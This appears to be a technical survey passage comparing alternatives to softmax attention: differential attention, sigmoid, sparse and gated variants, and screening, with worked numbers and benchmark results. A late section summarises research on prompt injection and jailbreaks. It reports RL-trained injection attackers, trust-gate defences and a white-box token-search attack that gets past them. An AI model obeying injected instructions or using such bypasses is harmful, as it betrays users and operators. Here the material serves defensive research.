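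In one speech recognition test, a constant bias worked poorly on longer inputs. Ramapuram and colleagues trained models on recordings that averaged 10–15 seconds and tested them on recordings of more than 30 seconds. With rotary position encoding, sigmoid attention had a word error rate of 21.8% when the bias was a learned constant and 8.6% when it was −log n, compared with 9.5% for softmax. With two other position encodings, the learned constant did about as well as −log n.

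## Subtracting a second attention map

Most of the alternatives to softmax described so far can at best reduce an irrelevant key's weight to zero. Differential attention, whose subtraction step Threshold Differential Attention borrows, also allows negative weights. Each head computes two sets of softmax weights, called attention maps, and subtracts a fraction of the second from the first. Any weight that both maps give to an irrelevant key then partly or wholly cancels. Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University introduced the method in *Differential Transformer* (2024) and compared it to noise-cancelling headphones. For one query, the output is

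output = (a_1 − λ b_1) v_1 + … + (a_n − λ b_n) v_n,

where a_i and b_i are key i's weights in the two maps, v_i is its value, and λ is a learned factor. Each map has its own queries and keys, but both use the same values.

Suppose the first map is the one from the running example and the second gives each of the 1,000 keys an equal weight of 0.001. With λ = 0.7, the subtraction lowers every key's weight by 0.0007. The relevant key's weight falls only from 0.288 to 0.287, while the total weight on the irrelevant keys falls from 0.71 to 0.013.

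The cancellation is this good because λ happens to be close to the value that would cancel the irrelevant keys exactly, which depends on how many irrelevant keys there are. The weights after subtraction always sum to 1 − λ, here 0.3.

| Keys | λ for exact cancellation | Relevant key at λ = 0.7 | All irrelevant keys at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.91 | −0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.287 | 0.013 |
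| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.039 | 0.26 |

With ten keys, λ = 0.7 subtracts far too much, taking the total weight on the irrelevant keys from 0.02 under softmax to −0.61. With 10,000 keys it subtracts too little, though their total weight of 0.26 is still much better than the 0.96 under softmax.

### When the two maps differ

The subtraction also works only if both maps spread their weight over the irrelevant keys in the same way. Suppose the second map divides its weight equally among 500 of the irrelevant keys. Each of those ends up with a weight of −0.0007, while the other 499 keep +0.0007. The weights on irrelevant keys still sum to only 0.012 because the positive and negative weights offset each other, but their absolute values sum to 0.70, almost the same as before the subtraction. If the value vectors have length 1 and point in independent random directions, the irrelevant part of the output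 keeps its typical length of 0.02, whereas matching maps would have reduced it to 0.0004.

Two identical maps don't help either, because the subtraction then multiplies every weight by 0.3 and leaves their proportions unchanged. The maps must give similar weights to the irrelevant keys and different weights to the relevant one. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so the model has to learn it.

### The 2024 experiments

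The original design keeps the number of parameters equal to an ordinary transformer's by using half as many heads, with values twice as long. All heads in a layer share one λ, which starts at 0.2 in the first layer and approaches 0.8 in the deepest ones. The model then rescales each head's output to a standard length.

Ye, Dong and colleagues trained models with 830 million to 13.1 billion parameters. According to their fitted curves, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters predicts text as well as an ordinary one with 11 billion. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss was 3.062 with differential attention and 3.087 with ordinary attention. Adding differential attention's rescaling to an ordinary model with equally few heads gave 3.086, so the rescaling alone does not explain the gain.

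They also measured the weight on irrelevant context, which they call attention noise, in models with 3 billion parameters. The ranges below cover the five depths at which they placed the answer in the text.

| | Ordinary attention | Differential attention |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the answer | 3–9% | 27–40% |
| Weight on irrelevant context | 49–54% | 1–2% |

These normalised figures may understate the noise. If the totals include negative weights, large positive and negative weights can cancel to give a total near zero, as in the example with 500 keys.

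The retrieval results do not depend on how one counts the attention weights. Each planted sentence assigned a number to a city, and the models had to return the numbers for one or two cities from a 4,000-token text.

| Planted sentences | Cities in the question | Ordinary attention | Differential attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 85% | 92% |
| 4 | 2 | 62% | 84% |
| 6 | 2 | 55% | 85% |

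The advantage appears only when the text contains several similar sentences. After further training on long texts, the differential model stayed accurate on texts of up to 64,000 tokens with eight planted sentences, while the ordinary model's accuracy gradually declined.

In slides about the paper, Ye and colleagues blame attention noise on softmax producing only positive weights and needing a wide range of scores to make some weights very small. Subtraction can produce small weights from a narrower range of scores. The largest score in a sample of 400,000 tokens was 318 in the ordinary model and 39 in the differential one, which makes the differential model's scores easier to store with fewer bits.

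### What trained models do with the subtraction

Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025, *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*) trained their own differential model to test whether its two maps share a background. The maps were very similar overall but less similar on the 5% of tokens with the highest weights, as cancellation requires.

However, the subtraction did not leave most weights close to zero. Outside the lowest layers, the differential model had fewer near-zero weights than an ordinary one, and the absolute values of its weights had higher entropy. Many weights were negative, and Kong and colleagues therefore argue that the model uses them to subtract misleading content, such as the wrong person's name when a sentence mentions two people.

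They then added a similar subtraction to models that were already trained, but applied it to the outputs of selected heads in each layer and kept the softmax. After further training on 887 million tokens, the average score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 60.2% to 64.2% on 11 benchmarks. Other ways of training on the same data reached at most 61.9%. This method has only one attention map, so the gain doesn't depend on subtracting one map from another. About 90% of the gain came from two benchmarks, so the average improvement on the other nine was small.

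Other groups have found smaller or inconsistent benefits. In *Integral Transformer*, Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) compared models with 1.2 billion parameters. The model with differential attention in the upper half of its layers averaged 47.6% on eight benchmarks, and the one with ordinary attention throughout averaged 47.2%. They also found that 41% of the differential weights on the beginning-of-sequence token were negative, and warned that this could discard useful information. If that token's value vector is short, as is usual for attention sinks, the sign of its weight has little effect on the output.

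Their own design scored 48.9%. It splits each query and key into eight parts and averages the parts' scores before the softmax. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the dot products of their parts, so the formula as written gives an ordinary score divided by a constant. Chance, or details such as scaling and position encoding, may therefore change these benchmark scores by more than the 0.4 points gained from differential attention.

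On retrieval, Duvvuri and colleagues found the opposite of the 2024 result. In texts of 2,048 tokens with six planted items, differential attention scored 26.0% and ordinary attention 38.8%. Their models had about a billion parameters and trained on about 6 billion tokens, while the original 3-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens. The two maps may need long training before they give irrelevant tokens similar weights, but neither study tested this. After further training on long texts, Duvvuri and colleagues' differential model did better than the ordinary one on all five long-document tasks, though both scored low.

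### Version 2

*Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) changes the design in three ways to make it faster and more stable in large models.

Differential Transformer V2 doubles the number of query heads and returns the values to their ordinary length. The original version had to load its longer values twice, which slowed text generation, and it needed custom software. In V2, the two query heads in a pair share the same keys and values, and the subtraction merges their outputs into one. The model stores no more keys and values than an ordinary transformer, so it generates text about as fast. When the researchers paired heads that had different keys and values, training became unstable and the loss rose. This makes sense, because weights on the same token can cancel only if they multiply the same value.

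Each head now computes its own λ for each token, using a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1. In the running example, the best λ ranges from 0.02 for ten keys to 0.96 for 10,000, so one value per layer cannot suit every context. However, the new λ, like an output gate, depends on the current token's vector and not directly on the scores. Fixing λ at 1 raised the loss and made the outputs too small at the start of training. Removing the sigmoid also raised the loss and made training less stable.

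Version 2 also removes the rescaling of each head's output. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 8,192 keys with unrelated values, its output is 1/√8,192 as long as a single value. Rescaling then multiplies the output by about 90, and Ye and colleagues found that this caused very large gradients in large training runs. In the original design, removing the rescaling had raised the loss from 3.062 to 3.122, which was higher than ordinary attention's. They attribute the original design's need for rescaling to its longer values and shared λ.

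Without rescaling, a head's output can be close to zero if its two maps are alike and λ is close to 1. For example, if the maps are identical and λ = 0.95, the output is 5% of its usual size. The head can then stay idle without an attention sink. The original version would have rescaled this small output to full length.

Ye and colleagues tested Version 2 in several models, including one with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. After a trillion training tokens, the loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than with ordinary attention. The loss also had fewer sudden jumps during training, and the largest activations were smaller. Version 2 also had a lower loss than an ordinary transformer with 50% more heads, which has the same number of parameters.

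They published these results while the experiments were still running and had not yet tested the models on long-context benchmarks. They say the design can help eliminate sinks but give no measurements of sinks or of the weight on irrelevant text. The evidence that differential attention reduces noise and improves retrieval therefore comes from the original version, which differs in all three respects.

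### Does the difference also disperse?

Tran and colleagues object that subtracting one dispersing map from another cannot prevent dispersion. If the scores in both maps have a spread of at most δ, every softmax weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. With λ = 1, the difference between two such weights is at most

(e^δ − e^(−δ)) / n,

which also shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For δ = 6 and 1,000 keys, this limit is 40%, practically the same as for softmax. Subtracting a positive number also can't raise the relevant key's weight above its weight in the first map.

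But Tran and colleagues also point out an advantage of differential attention, which can give an irrelevant key zero or negative weight, while softmax must give it at least e^(−δ)/n. The relevant key's weight still shrinks as the context grows, but the irrelevant keys' weight can shrink faster. With 10,000 keys, a uniform second map and λ = 0.96, the relevant key has a weight of 0.039 and the irrelevant keys have a combined weight of 0.0013, so the relevant key has about 29 times the weight of all the others together. Under softmax, the others together have 25 times the weight of the relevant key. The original version of differential attention then restores the output to a standard length, while Version 2 leaves it short.

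This advantage is harder to keep in longer contexts. With a uniform second map, an error of 0.01 in λ leaves a total weight of about 0.01 on the irrelevant keys. That is a quarter of the relevant key's weight when there are 10,000 keys, but 25 times its weight when there are a million. The two maps must also match more closely as the context grows. Subtraction can therefore greatly reduce the effect of dilution, but only to the extent that the model can control λ and the second map.

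An adversarial key keeps nearly all its weight unless the second map also gives it a high weight. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examines how the method responds to adversarial inputs.

### A gate between the two maps

Lygizou, Farsang and Grosu (2025), in *Differential Gated Self-Attention*, had already made the balance between the maps depend on the token before Version 2 appeared. For each token and head, a gate g between 0 and 1 gives key i the weight

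g a_i − (1 − g) b_i.

This design still rescales each head's output, so only the ratio of the two factors matters, and g = 0.59 has the same effect as λ = 0.7. When g is below one half, the second map has more weight than the first.

The method is meant to make models less sensitive to corrupted inputs, and Lygizou and colleagues say they added several kinds of noise to their training images. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the gated model averaged 78.1% over five runs, compared with 75.9% for an ordinary vision transformer. They do not report separate results for each type or level of noise, so we can't tell from this figure how well the gate handles corruption. They also added another connection around the attention step and did not test ungated differential attention on images, so the gate's own contribution is unclear.

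### LUCID: correcting for similar keys

Duvvuri and colleagues' LUCID uses a single softmax map and removes interference by changing the values. If two keys are similar, a query that matches one also gives weight to the other. LUCID corrects for this by subtracting part of the earlier token's value from the later one's. It first rescales every key to length √d, where d is its number of entries, and measures the similarity of keys t and i as

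s(t, i) = exp(k_t · k_i / √d − √d).

This is 1 for identical keys and smaller for all others. LUCID then works through the text from the beginning and replaces each value v_t with

y_t = v_t − the sum of s(t, i) y_i over all earlier tokens i.

The head averages these corrected values with ordinary softmax weights.

Suppose there are two keys with a similarity of 0.5. The corrected values are v_1 and v_2 − 0.5 v_1. A query equal to the second key gives the first key half as much weight as the second, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The output is

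1/3 v_1 + 2/3 (v_2 − 0.5 v_1) = 2/3 v_2,

and the first value cancels completely. The correction works in only one direction, though. A query equal to the first key produces 1/2 v_1 + 1/3 v_2, so some of the later value remains. LUCID therefore favours recent information when two keys are similar.

In retrieval tests, LUCID gave the relevant tokens 28.5% of the attention weight on average, compared with 18.2% for ordinary attention. It also avoids some of the learning problems of very sharp softmax weights. In the experiment that switched a small network from copying digits to computing running averages, the LUCID version learned the new task within a few thousand steps.

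## The modifications compared: long contexts, adversarial keys and cost

The table compares the rules that turn attention scores into weights. It leaves out output gates, which keep the softmax weights and scale the head's output afterwards.

| Rule | Can one key get exactly zero? | Can the total be zero? | Does an added key lower the other weights? | Does the rule depend on the number of keys? |
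|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | No | Yes | No |
| Softmax with a denominator term | No | Almost | Yes | No |
| Scalable-Softmax | No | No | Usually | Yes |
| Sparsemax, entmax | Yes | No | Only if it passes the threshold | No |
| Top-k softmax | Yes | No | Only if it is among the top k | No |
| Sigmoid, bias −log n | No | Almost | Very slightly, through the bias | Yes |
| ReLU divided by n | Yes | Yes | Very slightly, through the division | Yes |
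| Threshold Differential Attention | Yes | Yes | Very slightly, through the threshold | Yes |
| Screening | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Differential attention | Only by exact cancellation | Only if λ = 1 | Yes, in both maps | No |

Weights of exactly zero help reduce dilution, and letting the weights sum to zero allows a head to stay idle without an attention sink. If adding a key does not change the other weights, an adversarial key can contribute its own value but cannot take weight from the relevant key. A rule that does not depend on the number of keys needs no adjustment for texts longer than those in training.

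Screening has all four properties because Nakanishi designed it around them. Nakanishi, who compiled a similar table, notes that these properties do not guarantee good results in practice.

### Twelve mechanisms in one transformer

Nakanishi trained a transformer with 353 million parameters twelve times, changing only the attention mechanism. Each model saw about 275 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, with the same learning rate, and the parameter counts differed by at most 0.12%. Nakanishi then tested the models on texts of up to 131,072 tokens.

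The first test measured perplexity on the middle portions of 5,747 long books. The second was ABCDigits, in which each prompt is a shuffled list of lines such as "A=967892" and ends with a letter and an equals sign. The model must supply that letter's number exactly. The target line appears once, at one of five depths. Prompts of every length use 26 letters, so longer ones add copies of the same lines but no new kinds of distractor. The most common letter fills about half the list and others are rare, so the target's rarity does not make it stand out. Nakanishi ran 1,000 prompts for each of 30 combinations of length and depth.

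| Mechanism | Position encoding | Perplexity beyond 4,096 tokens | Retrieval beyond 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, softmax with 1 added to the denominator, Scalable-Softmax, entmax (α = 1.5), sigmoid, squared ReLU | Rotary | Rises abruptly without adjustment | Falls rapidly, even with adjustment |
| Sliding window of 2,048 tokens | Rotary | Fairly stable | Falls with length |
| ALiBi | Distance penalty | Fairly stable | Falls with length |
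| Forgetting Attention, which learns how fast older tokens fade | None | Fairly stable | Falls with length |
| Screening without a distance window | Rotary | No abrupt rise | Better than most alternatives, with adjustment |
| Screening with a window | Rotary | Better than without the window | Much better than without the window |
| Full screening | Rotation of two entries | Low throughout | 100% in all 30 combinations |

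The adjustment for rotary models consisted of YaRN's change to the position encoding and, for some mechanisms, a length correction. Perplexity alone is a poor test of long contexts, as the three mechanisms that favour nearby tokens show. A model can predict most words in a book from the preceding page, so it can score well without access to distant text.

The last three rows show the effect of each part of screening. The threshold alone prevented the abrupt rise in perplexity. Adding the learned distance window greatly improved retrieval, and replacing rotary encoding with the two-entry rotation made retrieval perfect. The window probably accounts for much of the advantage, because it limits how many keys most units must handle while a few units still see the whole text. But none of the twelve variants gave softmax heads the same learned window, so the comparison cannot show how much of the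 advantage requires the threshold.

These results also call for caution because the winning method was Nakanishi's own and each result comes from a single training run. All twelve models used settings chosen for the softmax transformer, which may not suit the others. For instance, Ramapuram and colleagues found that sigmoid attention needed an extra normalising layer to match softmax at 4,096 tokens, and Nakanishi does not mention one in the setup.

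Position encoding may matter even more. Vasylenko and colleagues' models did not use rotary encoding. With either Scalable-Softmax or entmax with length-adaptive scaling, the models usually found a planted item in texts about eight times as long as those in training. Nakanishi tested Scalable-Softmax with rotary encoding and entmax without length-adaptive scaling, so the failures of these two methods in the twelve-way comparison do not show that either must fail on long texts.

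Nakanishi tried to treat some competing methods fairly by reporting the best of three sliding-window sizes and the better of two versions of squared ReLU attention. Screening also succeeded on a second task. Two language models built from screening units, with 286 million and 1.3 billion parameters, found a planted pass key in every trial at every length up to 131,072 tokens.

### One adversarial key under each rule

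None of these tests includes an attacker. The table shows how the weights in the running example change when an attacker adds a key with a score of 7.25, the capture threshold. The scaled softmax uses the earlier factor of log n / log 100, which is 1.5 here. Differential attention uses λ = 0.7 and a second map that weights all keys equally.

| Rule | Relevant key before | Relevant key after | Adversarial key | Other 999 keys, after |
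|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.288 | 0.144 | 0.501 | 0.355 |
| Scaled softmax | 0.890 | 0.131 | 0.853 | 0.016 |
| Top-k softmax, k = 10 | 0.978 | 0.222 | 0.774 | 0.004 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 1 | 0.104 | 0.896 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Differential attention | 0.287 | 0.143 | 0.500 | −0.343 |
| Sigmoid, bias −log n | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.584 | 1.0 |
| ReLU divided by n | 0.0060 | 0.0060 | 0.0072 | 0 |

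Sparsemax and entmax remove the irrelevant keys completely, but they give the adversarial key the most weight. The irrelevant keys dilute both the relevant key and the adversarial one. Under softmax, they raise from 6 to 7.25 the score that the adversarial key needs to get half the weight, so a method that removes them lowers that score again.

Sparse normalisers guarantee a large weight to any key whose score exceeds the others by enough, whether the key is relevant or adversarial. If a context contains 1,000 irrelevant keys that all score 0, an added adversarial key needs a score of 6.9 to take half the weight under softmax, 1.4 under entmax with α = 1.5, and 0.5 under sparsemax. An attention sink would raise all three thresholds.

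*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) defines entmax in a way that helps explain the all-or-nothing result. Entmax chooses the weights that maximise the weighted average score plus an entropy term, which rewards spreading the weight. Softmax does the same with a different entropy, whose reward per unit of weight grows without limit as a key's weight approaches zero, so every key gets some weight. Entmax's reward stays finite, so a key gets zero weight if its score is far enough below the highest.

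Sparse weights help if the attacker cannot match the relevant key's score, since a key that scores well below it gets zero weight. But near a tie, small score changes shift the weights more than they do with softmax. If two keys share all the weight equally, a small increase in one key's score raises its weight at a rate of 0.25 per unit with softmax, 0.35 with entmax at α = 1.5 and 0.5 with sparsemax.

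In differential attention, the adversarial key also halves the irrelevant keys' weights in the first map, so subtracting the second map with λ = 0.7 now removes about twice as much weight from them as it should. Their combined weight falls from almost zero to −0.34. If the second map also gave the adversarial key half the weight, the subtraction would cut that key's weight to about 0.15, but the formula doesn't ensure this.

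Sigmoid attention leaves the relevant key's weight unchanged, whatever the adversarial key's score. However, ten adversarial keys scoring 7.25 would have a combined weight of 5.8, whereas all the weights in softmax sum to 1. Any later step that rescales the output would then shrink the relevant value's contribution. ReLU gives the adversarial key the smallest advantage in the table because its weights grow only in proportion to the scores, but those weights have no upper limit.

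### Attacks on differential attention

There are few published attacks on models with modified attention, and it is hard to find any for sparsemax, entmax, sigmoid attention or output gates. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) includes an "adversarial" test of sparsemax, but the test alters the attention weights rather than the input, to see whether a model can do without the original weights.

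The most direct evidence concerns differential attention in vision models, where one attention map is scaled by λ and subtracted from another. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues observe that most of the effect of a small input change cancels if the change pushes both maps in the same direction, but the effects add up if it pushes them in opposite directions. With λ = 0.8 and two equally sensitive maps, the difference is 0.2 times as sensitive as one map in the first case and 1.8 times as sensitive in the second. An attacker can look for changes of the second kind. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages these opposing effects because the maps must differ on important tokens, and they often found such effects in trained models.

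The table gives their results for four-layer models trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. An attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer.

| Attack | Success against ordinary attention | Success against differential attention |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 2 pixels wide | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| Patch 4 pixels wide | 40.7% | 45.6% |
| Patch 8 pixels wide | 61.4% | 64.7% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.5/255 | 18.7% | 23.6% |
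| Every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 23.1% | 28.2% |
| Every pixel, by up to 2/255 | 38.6% | 38.7% |
| Every pixel, by up to 4/255 | 64.9% | 63.2% |

Differential attention was more fragile under patches and very small changes, but not under the largest pixel changes. In single-layer models on CIFAR-10, attacks of up to 1/255 succeeded 41% of the time when λ, the strength of the subtraction, started training at 0.5, 85% at the default of 0.8 and 42% at 0.95. The formula for opposing maps predicts a steady rise with λ, so it cannot explain the drop at 0.95. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that subtracting too much cancels some of the sensitivity.

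Adding layers helped against the weakest attacks. On CIFAR-10, attacks at 1/255 succeeded less often as the number of layers rose, until the differential models were more robust than ordinary ones. At 4/255, attacks on both types succeeded most of the time. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the improvement to repeated cancellation of disturbances that affect both maps. They also compared CLIP, a larger model that matches images with text, with a differential version. The differential version was consistently more vulnerable on COCO photographs, but the difference on ImageNet was small.

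Training on attacked images reduced the single-layer model's vulnerability at 1/255 from 85% to 43%, but also reduced its accuracy on clean images from 87.0% to 73.8%. Training with changes a quarter as large raised clean accuracy to 95.2%. Such training rarely improves accuracy that much, so the original model may have been poorly trained, which would make its 85% vulnerability figure less informative.

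These are general-purpose attacks and, unlike those of Lovisotto and colleagues, do not specifically target attention weights. They show that subtraction can make a model more sensitive, but not how easily one key can capture a differential head. The tests also used the original design, before Version 2 changed how the model sets λ. Lygizou and colleagues tested their gated version only with synthetic noise, which does not necessarily push the two maps in opposite directions.

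### Limiting the length of the keys

Some changes keep the softmax but limit the scores. A long key can draw attention from many queries at once, because its length multiplies its score with each query. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by rescaling every key to length 1 while leaving the queries unchanged. Each query's length then controls how sharp its weights are, and no key can score higher than that length. If a query has length 8, an adversarial key can score at most 8, which would give it 68% of the weight in the running example.

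They tested a small vision transformer on ImageNet with four attacks that change the whole image.

| Test | Ordinary attention | QUEST |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| FGSM, a single step along the gradient | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| PGD, several such steps | 43.7% | 45.3% |
| SPSA, which estimates the gradient from random changes | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks | 26.6% | 27.3% |

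The gains are small. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points against AutoAttack, the strongest test, which is about the same as the gain on clean images. None of these attacks used a patch, the kind of attack against which limiting one key's score should matter most.

Govindarajan and colleagues also built a task in which keys can grow long without an attacker. A one-layer model had to find one unusual vector in a sequence, and in about half the examples a misleadingly easy clue marked it. In failed runs with ordinary attention, the keys carrying the clue grew longer during training, and the model never learned the general rule. QUEST learned the rule in 58% of runs across a range of settings, more than ordinary attention did. Rescaling both queries and keys almost always failed because the vector's length was part of the evidence.

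### Attacks on language models

In language models, the strongest results come from a method that gives each head labels showing which tokens are trusted. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, address indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the model reads. Their software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format. Each head learns a factor between 0 and 1 for every combination of query label and key label, and multiplies the exponentials of the scores by it. A head that follows instructions can therefore ignore untrusted text while other heads still attend to it. Unlike an output gate, this gate acts inside the softmax, so it can suppress one source and keep another.

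Suppose the relevant key in the running example is trusted, all the others are untrusted, and the head learns a factor of 0.1 for untrusted keys. An adversarial key scoring 7.25 then gets 22% of the weight instead of 50%, and the relevant key gets 63% instead of 14%. But the capture threshold rises only from 7.25 to 8.5, because the gate also suppresses the irrelevant keys that would otherwise take weight from the adversarial key. A tenfold reduction for the adversarial key alone would raise the threshold by 2.3.

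Shilov and colleagues tested two models with RL-Hammer, which trains another language model to write successful injections. The table gives the highest success rate of any attacker they trained. SecAlign, a defence, fine-tunes the model to ignore injected instructions.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Trust gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

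The low attack success rates may partly reflect weak attackers. An attacker trained directly against the gated GPT-OSS model succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. Attackers trained against SecAlign did better on the gated models than those trained on the gated models. Fixed injections from the same benchmark never succeeded against GPT-OSS, even without a defence, so a test with only those would have missed the weakness. The trained attackers' success against the undefended model also shows that a learned denominator term, which GPT-OSS already has, does not prevent prompt injection.

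Attackers with full access to the model can still get past trust gates. Shilov and colleagues used an AI system to refine an attack against the gated GPT-OSS over 50 rounds. The attack searches for 120 tokens to add to the injected text. Reaching a 50% success rate took about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign. Trust gates also depend on correct labels, as does Guardieiro and colleagues' boost for instruction tokens.

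Sharper attention can make a language model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to produce content it should refuse. In *Attention Slipping* (2025), sharpening attention by lowering its temperature to 0.2 reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks from 42% to 23% across four models, even when the attacks adapted to the defence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) argues that softmax layers capable of sharper weights give less stable explanations of a model's decisions, but this does not contradict the jailbreak results because it concerns only the explanations. The effect of temperature on jailbreaks presumably depends on whether the safe instruction or the attack has the higher scores.

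A gate on each value might remove an adversarial contribution that an output gate would let through, because it can suppress one unhelpful value and keep the others. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) compares a learned denominator term with gates that scale each value according to its own content. In models with 350 million parameters, the term lowered the loss by 0.010 and adding a value gate lowered it by a further 0.009, although the uncertainty was large. Both mechanisms also gave some protection when Wang disturbed the values during testing. The disturbance was not an attack, however, and an adversary who knew the gate could look for a harmful value that it lets through.

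### Speed, software and conversion

Ordinary softmax attention runs on highly optimised GPU programs, so a new attention rule can be slow until someone writes an equally good program for it. Length-dependent scaling and output gates avoid this problem because they only multiply the queries before attention or the result afterwards. According to Tan and colleagues, most sparse attention methods still apply softmax to the keys they select, so they need new software mainly for the selection.

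| Change | Software | Use with an already trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Length-dependent factor | Standard program | Works without training, though fine-tuning can help |
| Output gate | Standard program and a multiplication | Main tests trained models with it from the start |
| Top-k or block selection | Special program for selection | DeepSeek and MiniMax converted models through further training |
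| Entmax over all keys | AdaSplash | Main tests trained models with it from the start |
| Sigmoid attention | TritonSigmoid and others | Main tests trained models with it from the start |
| Differential attention, Version 2 | Standard program and a subtraction | Main tests trained models with it from the start |
| Screening | Custom program | Main tests trained models with it from the start |
| Trust gates | Adjustment to the scores | Works after training only the gates |

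Specialised programs may also lack features of the standard ones. Several of the public programs in Nakanishi's comparison could not stop tokens from attending to unrelated documents packed into the same training sequence, so Nakanishi turned this restriction off for all twelve models.

Speed comparisons often involve more than the attention rule. With 1.3 billion parameters, an ordinary transformer took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long as Nakanishi's screening model to process a prompt and produce the first token. The ratio stayed in that range from 2,048 to 131,072 tokens. Screening can skip tokens outside a unit's distance window, but that saves little time on a short text, so much of the difference must come from other parts of the design, such as its shorter queries and keys. The measurement also excludes the time spent generating the rest of the answer.

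Replacing the softmax in a finished model is difficult because its heads were trained with weights that always sum to 1. Take a head with a sink that scores 12, a relevant key that scores 6 and 999 keys that score 0. Softmax gives the relevant key 0.25% of the weight and the 999 others 0.6% together. With the same scores, sigmoid attention would give the relevant key a weight of about 0.29 and the 999 others a combined weight of about 1.0, so a head that contributed almost nothing would contribute a great deal. The model would need further training to lower those scores or change the values. For future research on attention sinks, Su and colleagues suggest more efficient ways to adapt trained models and standard tests for comparing the remedies.

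Trust gates need unusually little training because they leave the rest of the model unchanged. Shilov and colleagues trained 46,080 parameters for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 349 million for SecAlign. If all keys have the same label, the factors cancel in the softmax and the head behaves as before. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the gated Llama model scored 54.8% with five worked examples in the prompt, while the original scored 56.3% and the SecAlign version 16.1%.
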